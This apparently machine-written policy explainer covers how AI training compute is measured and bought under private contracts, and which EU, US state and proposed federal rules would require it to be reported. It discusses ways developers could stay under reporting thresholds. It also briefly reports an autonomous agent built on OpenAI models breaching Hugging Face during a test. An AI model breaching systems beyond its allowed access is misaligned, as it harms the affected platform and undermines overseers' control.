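# Reporting rules for computing power sold under private contracts

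## How computing power for AI training is measured and sold

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several laws and proposals require companies to report large amounts of it to a public authority. A run-based duty falls on the developer, the company that trains the model, and depends on the size of a training run. A seller-based duty falls on the compute provider, a company that gives others the use of AI chips, or on the chip supplier, and depends on what that company supplies and to whom. Developers of the largest models buy much of their compute through individually negotiated contracts whose terms stay mostly private. Whether these purchases escape the reporting rules depends partly on the wording of the rules and partly on whether anyone in the market is able to count the compute.

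The evidence suggests that buyers usually make large purchases of computing power through privately negotiated contracts rather than at posted prices. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of purchases made this way.

### The size of a training run

A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further. The developer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both need similar hardware, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and other chips that carry out many simple calculations at once.

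The unit of size is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Makers rate their chips in FLOP per second, a speed. The size of a training run is a total, with no time in it, and the two are easy to mix up because the abbreviations look alike. The connection between them is:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

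A chip's peak speed is the maker's rating, and it varies with the number format because the same chip works faster on less precise numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chips deliver to the model in practice. It stays well below one because chips wait for data and for each other, and some fail. Sellers compete on utilisation, and CoreWeave, a US firm that rents out AI chips, claims in its *2025 Annual Report* to achieve better utilisation than the reference targets of the chip maker Nvidia.

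Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit format common in training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens of training data therefore also needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

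Having two ways to calculate the total helps oversight because different companies hold the inputs. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens. The compute provider knows how many chips it supplied, of what type and for how long, so by assuming full utilisation it can calculate the maximum compute the customer could have used. In the example, that maximum is 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. If a developer splits its work between two providers, each can calculate a maximum only for its own part.

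*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use the billing records and basic technical data they already hold to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute a job consumed, rather than only its upper limit. They would need access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as what data went into the training. The paper also notes that customers may disguise one kind of job as another, and that making classification methods withstand this is an unsolved problem.

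Governments use training compute as a trigger for oversight largely because it can be counted and few companies can afford much of it. The most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Heim and colleagues point out, so a rule aimed at very large amounts affects only a small group of customers. Authorities otherwise depend on what AI companies choose to report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to obscure this information. Chips and the firms that rent them out provide a second source. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and possibly a loose one. It works best for identifying which developers are worth questioning.

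### What a private contract can look like

A bilateral compute contract is an individually negotiated agreement between one seller and one buyer for chips or computing capacity. Buyers can instead pay list price on standard terms or buy on an exchange. The table shows the typical arrangement for each form of negotiated contract, though actual contracts mix these forms.

| Form | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who decides what runs | How payment works |
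|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity at a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Buyer | Fixed commitment over several years, usually take-or-pay |
| Lease of a dedicated cluster | Provider or a financing company | Provider runs the hardware; buyer often manages the software | Buyer | Regular lease payments, with reductions if service falls short |
| Hosting of the buyer's own chips | Buyer | Host supplies building, power and cooling; buyer or a contractor runs the machines | Buyer | Purchase price to the chip supplier, then rent and power charges to the host |
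| Special-purpose company with leaseback | A company set up to hold the assets and their debt | Lessee or a contractor | Lessee | Rent, sometimes with a guarantee of the assets' value at the end |
| Resale | A provider further up the chain | That provider | The reseller's customer | Customer pays the reseller, which pays the provider on separate terms |

Ownership changes from row to row. The right to decide what runs on the chips stays with whoever finally uses them.

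CoreWeave normally sells reserved capacity, though customers can also pay as they go. A customer that reserves capacity commits to a specified amount for several years on a take-or-pay basis, meaning it owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. The term starts on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. At the end of 2025, the average contract ran for about five years.

Sellers want take-or-pay contracts because of how they raise money. CoreWeave finances its building mainly with debt tied to particular assets, and customer contracts support that debt. A large contract therefore often has to exist before the chips do. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's briefing on such deals, describes banks reviewing and amending the customer's terms during negotiations so that they can lend against the final contract. According to the briefing, most of these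 contracts are novel to some degree because deals of this type did not exist 18 to 24 months earlier, and there is no established market standard. This partly explains why buyers do not simply buy at a listed price.

The same lawyers warn that a take-or-pay commitment can be less firm than it looks. If service drops below the agreed level, the customer may have a right to withhold payment, and credits for poor service can reduce the amount owed. This complicates inferring compute from a contract's headline value, which is a price for having chips available. The customer may pay it and leave some of the chips idle, or pay less because the chips were out of service.

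A dedicated cluster gives the customer exclusive use of particular machines, while reserved capacity gives it a quantity of computing power. In practice the two can differ little. CoreWeave runs its customers' software directly on the hardware, without virtualisation, and isolates each customer's cluster from the others. A customer with reserved capacity of this kind has most of what a lessee has. The contract also does not determine how the chips are used. CoreWeave advertises that customers can move capacity between training and inference as their needs change, so a customer with ten thousand chips under contract may use them for one very large training run, several small ones or none.

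Hosting is harder to fit into the usual idea of selling compute, because the host rents out floor space, electricity and cooling, while the customer owns the chips. CoreWeave is a customer in such arrangements. It leases data centre space in several countries, and its rent costs rose by about $566 million in 2025. A developer that rents chips from CoreWeave may therefore use one company's machines in another company's building, under two contracts, only one of which the developer signed.

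A special-purpose company lets a firm use assets without owning them. The prominent example is a joint venture that Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed in 2025 around a two-gigawatt data-centre project in Louisiana. A company that Blue Owl created issued more than $27 billion of debt, and Meta leases the facility for four years with options to renew for four years at a time, as Clifford Chance explain. Meta also guaranteed a residual value. The arrangement kept the debt and the asset off Meta's balance sheet. This deal covers a whole campus, but a financing company can hold chips in the same way. Nvidia has a similarly circular arrangement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company. Nvidia invests in Lambda, Lambda buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia in effect leases them back for its own AI work.

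When compute is resold, the company that signs the contract with the provider is not the end customer, the company that benefits from the compute. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), but Microsoft is also a large seller of cloud capacity, so its name on the contract does not show whose models ran on those chips. Compute can also be resold several times, and each company in the chain may know only the companies it buys from and sells to.

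Some contracts include a guarantor that does not own, operate or use the chips. Google, for example, has agreed to guarantee the lease payments of Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Gianluca Bacchiocchi, a partner at Clifford Chance, suggests that such guarantees may also encourage recipients to use Google's chips or other services. The guarantor primarily supplies credit, but it also has influence over what gets built.

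### Large contracts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed a master services agreement with CoreWeave and committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, which would average a little over $2 billion a year. *Primary documents*, a third-party compilation, quotes the $11.9 billion figure from a CoreWeave filing. The figure excludes anything the two companies added later.

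Nvidia made a different kind of commitment to CoreWeave in September 2025. Under a $6.3 billion order form, it must pay through 13 April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes the effect as turning a supplier into an insurer of demand. The amount of compute Nvidia receives depends on how much CoreWeave's other customers buy, and could be zero. A reporting rule that counted the contract's full value as a purchase of compute would therefore overstate what Nvidia receives, perhaps greatly, but one that ignored the contract would miss any capacity Nvidia did receive.

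Meta's Louisiana project is the largest of these by power. Its two gigawatts are more than twice the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave had active for all its customers, across 43 data centres, at the end of 2025. CoreWeave had contracted for about 3.1 gigawatts in total, most of it still to be built or switched on. The $27 billion is debt that investors hold, not the price of the lease.

OpenAI also buys capacity from Oracle and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic buys it from Google and Amazon, and Microsoft and Meta buy it from the Dutch company Nebius. These are also negotiated agreements, and several are larger than OpenAI's March 2025 contract with CoreWeave.

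The total of one seller's contracts shows the trend better than any single deal. A company's revenue backlog is the money it expects to collect under contracts customers have already signed. CoreWeave's was about $15 billion at the start of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it reached $30 billion by the middle of the year and $55.6 billion a quarter later because of contracts with Meta, OpenAI and the French developer Poolside. CoreWeave put it at $66.8 billion at the end of December, and Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives $99.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026. These sums depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity, and part of them is its own estimate. Remaining performance obligations, a stricter accounting measure, were $60.7 billion at the end of 2025.

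The company's revenue was $5.1 billion in 2025, and its year-end backlog equals about thirteen years of sales at that rate. A company in this position relies on committed contracts and has little need for casual customers. The commitments also come from few customers. A single customer made up 85% of the backlog at the start of 2025. By the end of the year none exceeded 35%, but three or four buyers could still account for nearly all of it. A rule requiring sellers to report contracts of this size would therefore involve short lists of customers.

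These announcements rarely include the number of chips. Converting dollars into a chip count requires the price per chip-hour, which is the term the parties have most reason to keep secret. Gigawatts are somewhat more useful because each type of chip draws a known amount of power, but the figure is for a site, which may have several customers or several generations of hardware.

### How much compute sells at a public price

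A buyer who does not want to negotiate can rent chips on demand at a posted hourly price. Providers also sell spot capacity, which is cheap time on chips that would otherwise be idle. They can take these chips back at short notice. Neither option suits a training run that needs ten thousand connected chips for three months, so probably little frontier training happens this way.

The closest thing to an official view comes from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026), the CFTC asked the public how it should treat financial contracts tied to the price of compute. Its preliminary understanding is that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions" and that private bilateral agreements account for most of the economic value. It also asked whether anyone has audited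 the data and what proportion of transactions takes place at publicly disclosed prices, which suggests that it does not have that figure.

The commission's view deserves some weight, though it is preliminary and covers compute of every kind, including inference and purchases by small firms. It probably applies more strongly to AI training alone, because customers who rent a few chips for an afternoon are the most likely to pay the posted price. According to its accounts, CoreWeave's revenue comes "primarily" from committed contracts, which is consistent with the commission's view. But a committed contract is not necessarily a negotiated one. A customer can commit for a year on a provider's standard terms, or on those terms with a private discount, and the point at which such a contract stops being a standard purchase depends on how the term is defined.

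Carmen Li, chief executive of the data company Silicon Data, says that for years two companies could buy identical GPU capacity at wildly different prices, with no way to know which had the better deal. Her remark appears in an announcement by CME Group (2026), which operates the largest US futures exchanges. Li has an interest in the claim because Silicon Data sells the price index meant to solve this problem, but the CFTC describes the market similarly.

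Exchanges have been trying to create a public price for computing power. CME first announced compute futures in May 2026. In the announcement, Li called the market "highly fragmented", with prices that vary between providers, regions and forms of contract (CME Group, 2026). In August, CME planned to start trading two contracts on 5 October, one on Nvidia's H100 chip and one on its newer B200, each representing a month's rent of the chip. Intercontinental Exchange, a rival operator, plans futures on a different index, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*.

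CME missed its launch date, after The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that approval would not come in time. On 29 October, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the commission had received more than 100 responses and that the exchanges were still preparing to launch. Perpetual contracts on compute, which have no expiry date, already trade in offshore markets, and private platforms match buyers and sellers of physical capacity for future delivery, as Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* notes.

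None of this yet gives a developer another way to obtain chips. CME and Intercontinental Exchange plan futures that settle in cash. When a contract expires, one side pays the other the difference in price, and no computing capacity changes hands. The training run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for three months, which equals 30,000 of CME's one-month contracts. A developer that held all 30,000 would be protected against a rise in rents but would still have no chips to train a model on. The CFTC expects most early contracts to settle in cash because delivering computing capacity is difficult. Contracts for physical delivery would give the buyer that capacity. The private matching platforms belong with bilateral contracts, since each trade still joins one seller to one buyer.

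The futures may not reveal much about the large deals either. CME's indexes track on-demand rents, but if the commission is right, most of the market's value is in long private agreements at other prices. The CFTC worries that a provider could move such an index by changing its own posted rates. It also asks whether a futures market would make providers more or less willing to disclose their private reservations and how much capacity they have already committed. Since either is possible, the futures are a weak reason to expect the market to become transparent without a legal duty.

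Much frontier compute is never sold. Google, Meta and Microsoft train models in large data centres they own, so they may buy only the chips from outside. Estimates of the total value of AI compute are rough. Federico Bandi, in a July 2026 paper that the CFTC cites, values the yearly services of all installed AI compute at between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion as of late 2025. He starts from the stock of chips, which should include those that owners use themselves. CoreWeave publishes more detail than any other seller, but its 2025 revenue is only about 1% of the lower figure.

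Nobody appears to have measured how much of the training compute for the largest models comes from negotiated contracts, list-price purchases and the developers' own data centres, or how much contracted capacity is used for training. Heim and colleagues therefore propose counting internal supply as compute provision, which would prevent a developer from avoiding oversight by classing its usage as internal or failing to identify itself as a customer.

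## Reporting duties triggered by a training run

Buying compute privately does not exempt a developer from the main run-based laws. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all count the computation that went into a model, whether the developer rented capacity, leased a cluster or used its own data centre. These laws are weak in what they require once a run is large enough. Only the EU requires the developer to notify a public authority about the model. The state laws use the size of the run to determine which companies must publish safety documents and report accidents.

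An authority learns from a notice that a particular model exists or soon will, and roughly how much computation it takes. A safety framework is less useful for finding out what is being trained, because it describes how a company manages severe risks across all its large models and can stay the same while the company trains several new ones. An incident report comes only after something has gone wrong.

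President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry what it calls systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the class because of its capabilities or reach. The run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would be about three times the threshold.

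Article 52 requires the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of models in the class and can add unreported models that it discovers.

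Companies that buy compute under contract may learn early that a model will cross the threshold. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know the outcome before training ends. A signed contract for tens of thousands of chips is some evidence of that knowledge, but it is not conclusive because the buyer may intend to use the chips for inference. The date is harder to dispute under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which call for a developer to estimate the total compute before starting the main pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold.

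The recitals also give "cumulative" a broad meaning. The total includes computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning (later training that adapts the model) and generating synthetic data (material written by a model and used to train the new one). A developer therefore cannot stay under 10²⁵ FLOP by splitting these stages among several suppliers.

The guidelines let a developer use either of the counting methods described earlier, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The method based on parameters and tokens needs nothing from the seller. The Act does not require the developer to name the companies that supplied the chips, either in the notice or in the technical documentation. The technical documentation covers the computational resources and training time, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it.

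Developers of systemic-risk models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty requires a report only when a serious incident occurs, whereas the notice is due for every model above the threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores) or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so the law can apply before the run ends.

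That does not trigger a duty to notify the state. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but does not have to give the amount of compute. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

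Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest California comes to requiring notice of an unreleased model, but they cover risk, and a company could write one without saying how many training runs it had under way or how large they were.

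New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow the California law closely, with the same 10²⁶ trigger and, for most of the duties, the same revenue threshold. Incident reports are due sooner than in California, within 72 hours, and go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office to register the company and its owners. These filings give New York a list of developers, which California lacks, but not a list of training runs.

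Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further on checking by introducing annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules. These audits are different from a notice of a training run. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains a federal bill, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes. SB 315's trigger is therefore probably also 10²⁶ operations, but a developer would need to check the statute to confirm that and the deadlines for incident reports.

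Other states have tried the same design. Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required safety incidents to be reported within 15 days. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). California may add to its own law. In November 2026 it put forward proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). These monitors could at least see which training runs were in progress.

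### How a large run can still go unreported

All these laws rely on the developer's own count. The EU has guidelines on how to make one, but the California statute gives only a threshold and a list of what to include, with no method or margin of error. Suppose a developer's true total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and its estimate is 9.3 × 10²⁵. The error is within the 30% that the Commission would accept, but it puts the model below the American threshold. An honest developer could make this error, because utilisation over a run lasting months is hard to measure and teams differ in whether they count failed attempts and restarts. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so the largest developers pass it by a wide margin and only smaller ones would gain from a low estimate.

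Nobody else has to report a figure that an authority could compare with the developer's. Compute providers have the records to estimate one, but the run-based laws do not require them to submit it. An auditor with access to a company's invoices could check the compute count, but a company that has estimated itself below the threshold does not have to hire an auditor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These voluntary audits have the same limit, because they will take place at companies already known to be training large models.

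Revenue conditions leave out labs that have a great deal of investors' money but nothing to sell, because investment does not count as revenue. Such a lab could sign a compute contract worth several billion dollars, train a model well above 10²⁶ operations and still fall outside California's large-developer class. It would have to produce a transparency report if it released the model and an incident report if something went wrong, but not a published framework or the quarterly summaries. The 10²⁶ threshold already exempts most of the universities and small firms that the revenue condition is usually said to protect, since few small firms can pay for such a run.

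The EU duties also depend on release, because they apply only to a company that places a model on the EU market. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and its recitals exempt some purely internal uses. A developer planning an EU release has to notify early, possibly before training starts, but one that intends to keep its model in-house or sell it only outside the EU may have nothing to notify. California's definition does not depend on release, so its framework duty and quarterly summaries also cover models that a large developer uses only internally. Neither law ensures notice of a large training run when the developer keeps the resulting model in-house.

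A group of companies could put pre-training in one subsidiary and reinforcement learning in another, then argue under SB 53 that neither had used 10²⁶ operations. The statute adds affiliates together when it measures revenue but has no equivalent rule for compute, and its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that one person has used or intends to use. A court might well reject the argument, because the statute counts later modifications towards the model's total. The argument would be harder to make under the EU text, since the cumulative total belongs to the model and the Act also covers a company that has a model developed for it. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines, an outside company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

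### The federal bills

Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July as H.R. 9925, has the clearest trigger of these proposals. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sets no condition on the source of the compute. Its definition covers models that a company makes available or uses in commerce, so keeping a model in-house would not by itself avoid the law.

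The bill classifies developers by revenue and spending as well as compute. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending includes amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development and training, however the company treats them in its accounts or for tax. A lease that keeps chips off the balance sheet would therefore count, to the extent that the chips are used for development. Payments for inference apparently would not, so a company that switches rented chips between the two uses would have to divide the rental payments. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, a lab that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not be a large developer.

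The bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would add up the revenue and spending of indirectly linked companies in a corporate group but leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Congress could fix this by changing a few words.

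Large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce before developing or operating a frontier model, once a transition period had passed. The registration, renewed each year, would list the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models, runs or compute. Other duties resemble those in state laws: a transparency report on release, a published framework, an annual audit and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records. The bill would let auditors and these organisations see whatever records they reasonably need, which could include compute contracts, but it would not require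 them to check the compute count.

Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. It would keep state laws that are more protective in force, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that no bill text had followed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, so the July text remains the best guide to the trigger.

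The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill covers a system if the computing for its training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

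Using cloud prices prevents a developer from getting under the threshold through a large private discount. But those prices are hard to find if the CFTC is right that posted rates cover only a small part of the market. The bill has a larger gap for unreleased models, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

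The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give the government more direct knowledge of training by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require developers to keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is compute. A limit on compute would give companies a much stronger reason to undercount it than a duty to publish a framework does, and evaluators would need a way to check the figure. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

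Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Applying for a licence would in effect notify the government about the model, but only at the end of training, and a developer with no plans to release would have no reason to apply. Hashim and colleagues give no compute trigger or reporting deadline for either bill. They compare the proposals by the power each would give the government to test and block models.

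Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has circulated its own draft bill. Politico published the leaked text in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. That dispute is about what the government may do with a model it already knows about, and it leaves open how the government would learn that such a model exists.

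None of these proposals appears to place a reporting duty on compute sellers. Trahan's summary of the July bill lists obligations only for developers and verification organisations, and the published descriptions of the SAFE, MONITOR and Kill Switch bills concern the companies that build or offer AI systems.

### One model trained under three contracts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on capacity from three sellers. It uses the first contract for pre-training (6 × 10²⁵ FLOP), the second for reinforcement learning (3.5 × 10²⁵) and the third for further fine-tuning (2.5 × 10²⁵). The developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has spent more than $1 billion on AI development over three years. It releases the model in Europe and the United States in mid-2027.

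| Law or bill | Is the model covered? | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, at twelve times the threshold | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP; later, reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No notice of the run; public framework, public report at release, quarterly risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, incident reports within 15 days |
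| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No notice of the run; company registration, public framework and report, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably | Annual independent audit from 2028; other duties probably close to California's |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, if enacted and in force | No notice of the run; company registration, framework, audit, report at release, incident reports within 72 hours |
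| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not in its first year, if enacted | Incident reports within 15 days once the system has earned $500 million in the previous year |

The SAFE and MONITOR bills would probably add testing or approval before release, subject to whatever triggers their final texts contain.

No single contract supplied 10²⁶ FLOP, but the laws in force require the developer to add up the computing power used in all stages. The pre-training contract alone is enough to trigger the EU's reporting duty. The Commission would receive its notice around the start of training, while California and New York might receive nothing specific to this model until its release.

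The Kill Switch Act's cost test is in dollars, so the run's computing power has to be converted into a cost. On the chips in the earlier example, at the same utilisation, the run takes about 83 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.20 per chip-hour. Cloud companies have generally charged more than that for such chips, so the model would very likely meet the cost test. Unless the regulator treated the model as a new version of an existing product, it would fail the revenue test at first because a new system has no earnings from the previous year.

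Even with the same chip purchases and invoices from the same three sellers, the result could change if the developer used the third contract's chips to generate synthetic training data. The EU total would stay at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's statute lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. On a narrow reading, the California total would fall to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model would no longer be a frontier model there.

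## Reporting duties placed on sellers of computing power

In 2024 the US Commerce Department twice proposed rules that would have required companies other than a model's developer to report information about computing power. The January proposal would have required cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers and report transactions that could allow those customers to train a large model. The September proposal, from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters, which are groups of machines networked closely enough to work on one job. Neither proposal is in force, and the department appears never to have finalized either.

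Both carried out parts of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order called for developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster was to report its location and total computing power. The order's temporary threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models.

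### The January 2024 cloud proposal

The January proposal applied to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the industry's name for renting out basic computing resources. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text, which defines an IaaS product as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software that is "not predefined". The definition expressly includes machines dedicated to a single customer. A developer that leased a whole cluster would therefore have been buying an IaaS product, as would someone who rented one server for an afternoon.

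The proposal defines an account as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person" in which the transactions are recorded. The definition does not mention price or standard terms, so it would have covered a privately negotiated contract. The proposal also gives an example of a less obvious private deal, in which a US cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays part of the investment in credits for computing time. The cloud company would have to report the transaction if it had reason to believe that the developer would use those credits to train a large model.

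Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify its identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. They would also have had to report a "covered transaction" within 15 days, meaning a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft. California and New York do not require such specific information about a training run.

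The proposal left the technical conditions, including how large a model had to be, to later notices from the department. A provider's duty also depended on "knowledge", which *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains as covering both actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. The department could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not safely avoid the duty by not asking about a customer's plans.

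The proposed duties did not apply to an account for a customer's own use once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States and any company organised under US law. The US subsidiary of a widely held foreign company might have no individual owner with a 25% stake, and its status would then depend on who substantially controlled it. The reporting duty also covered transactions on behalf of foreign persons, so an American company buying compute for a foreign developer would not have been exempt.

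Resale received more attention here than in any of the run-based laws. A reseller is a company that opens an account to offer the products to somebody else. A US reseller would have counted as a provider, with the same duties towards its own customers. A foreign reseller would have reported covered transactions to the US provider, which would have passed the reports to the department within 30 days of the transaction. The definition depends on why the account was opened, so a foreign company that reserved capacity for its own use and later sold the surplus might not have been a reseller at first.

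The proposal did not on its face apply to non-US providers, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. If a Dutch cloud company had sold capacity in Europe to a French developer, the department would not have learned of it.

### The September 2024 proposal on runs and clusters

The BIS proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, had two reporting triggers. The first was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The second was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. BIS raised the network speed from the executive order's 100 gigabits per second and dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It still required the links to be "data center networking", so it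 is somewhat unclear whether machines at separate sites count.

At the H100's 16-bit rating of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach this threshold. The chip is about twice as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, so 50,000 would be enough if performance were measured that way. BIS did not say which format to use, but it specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one.

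A cluster of 40,000 H100s falls below the threshold in either format. At 40% utilisation, it could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. The developer would have had to report that run, but the company that owned the chips would not have had to report anything to BIS.

Both triggers applied to a "covered US person", which meant much the same as "US person" in the January proposal. The term included the foreign branches of US companies but did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies organised under foreign law. A US provider could therefore have put a cluster in a Norwegian subsidiary and argued that the subsidiary did not have to report.

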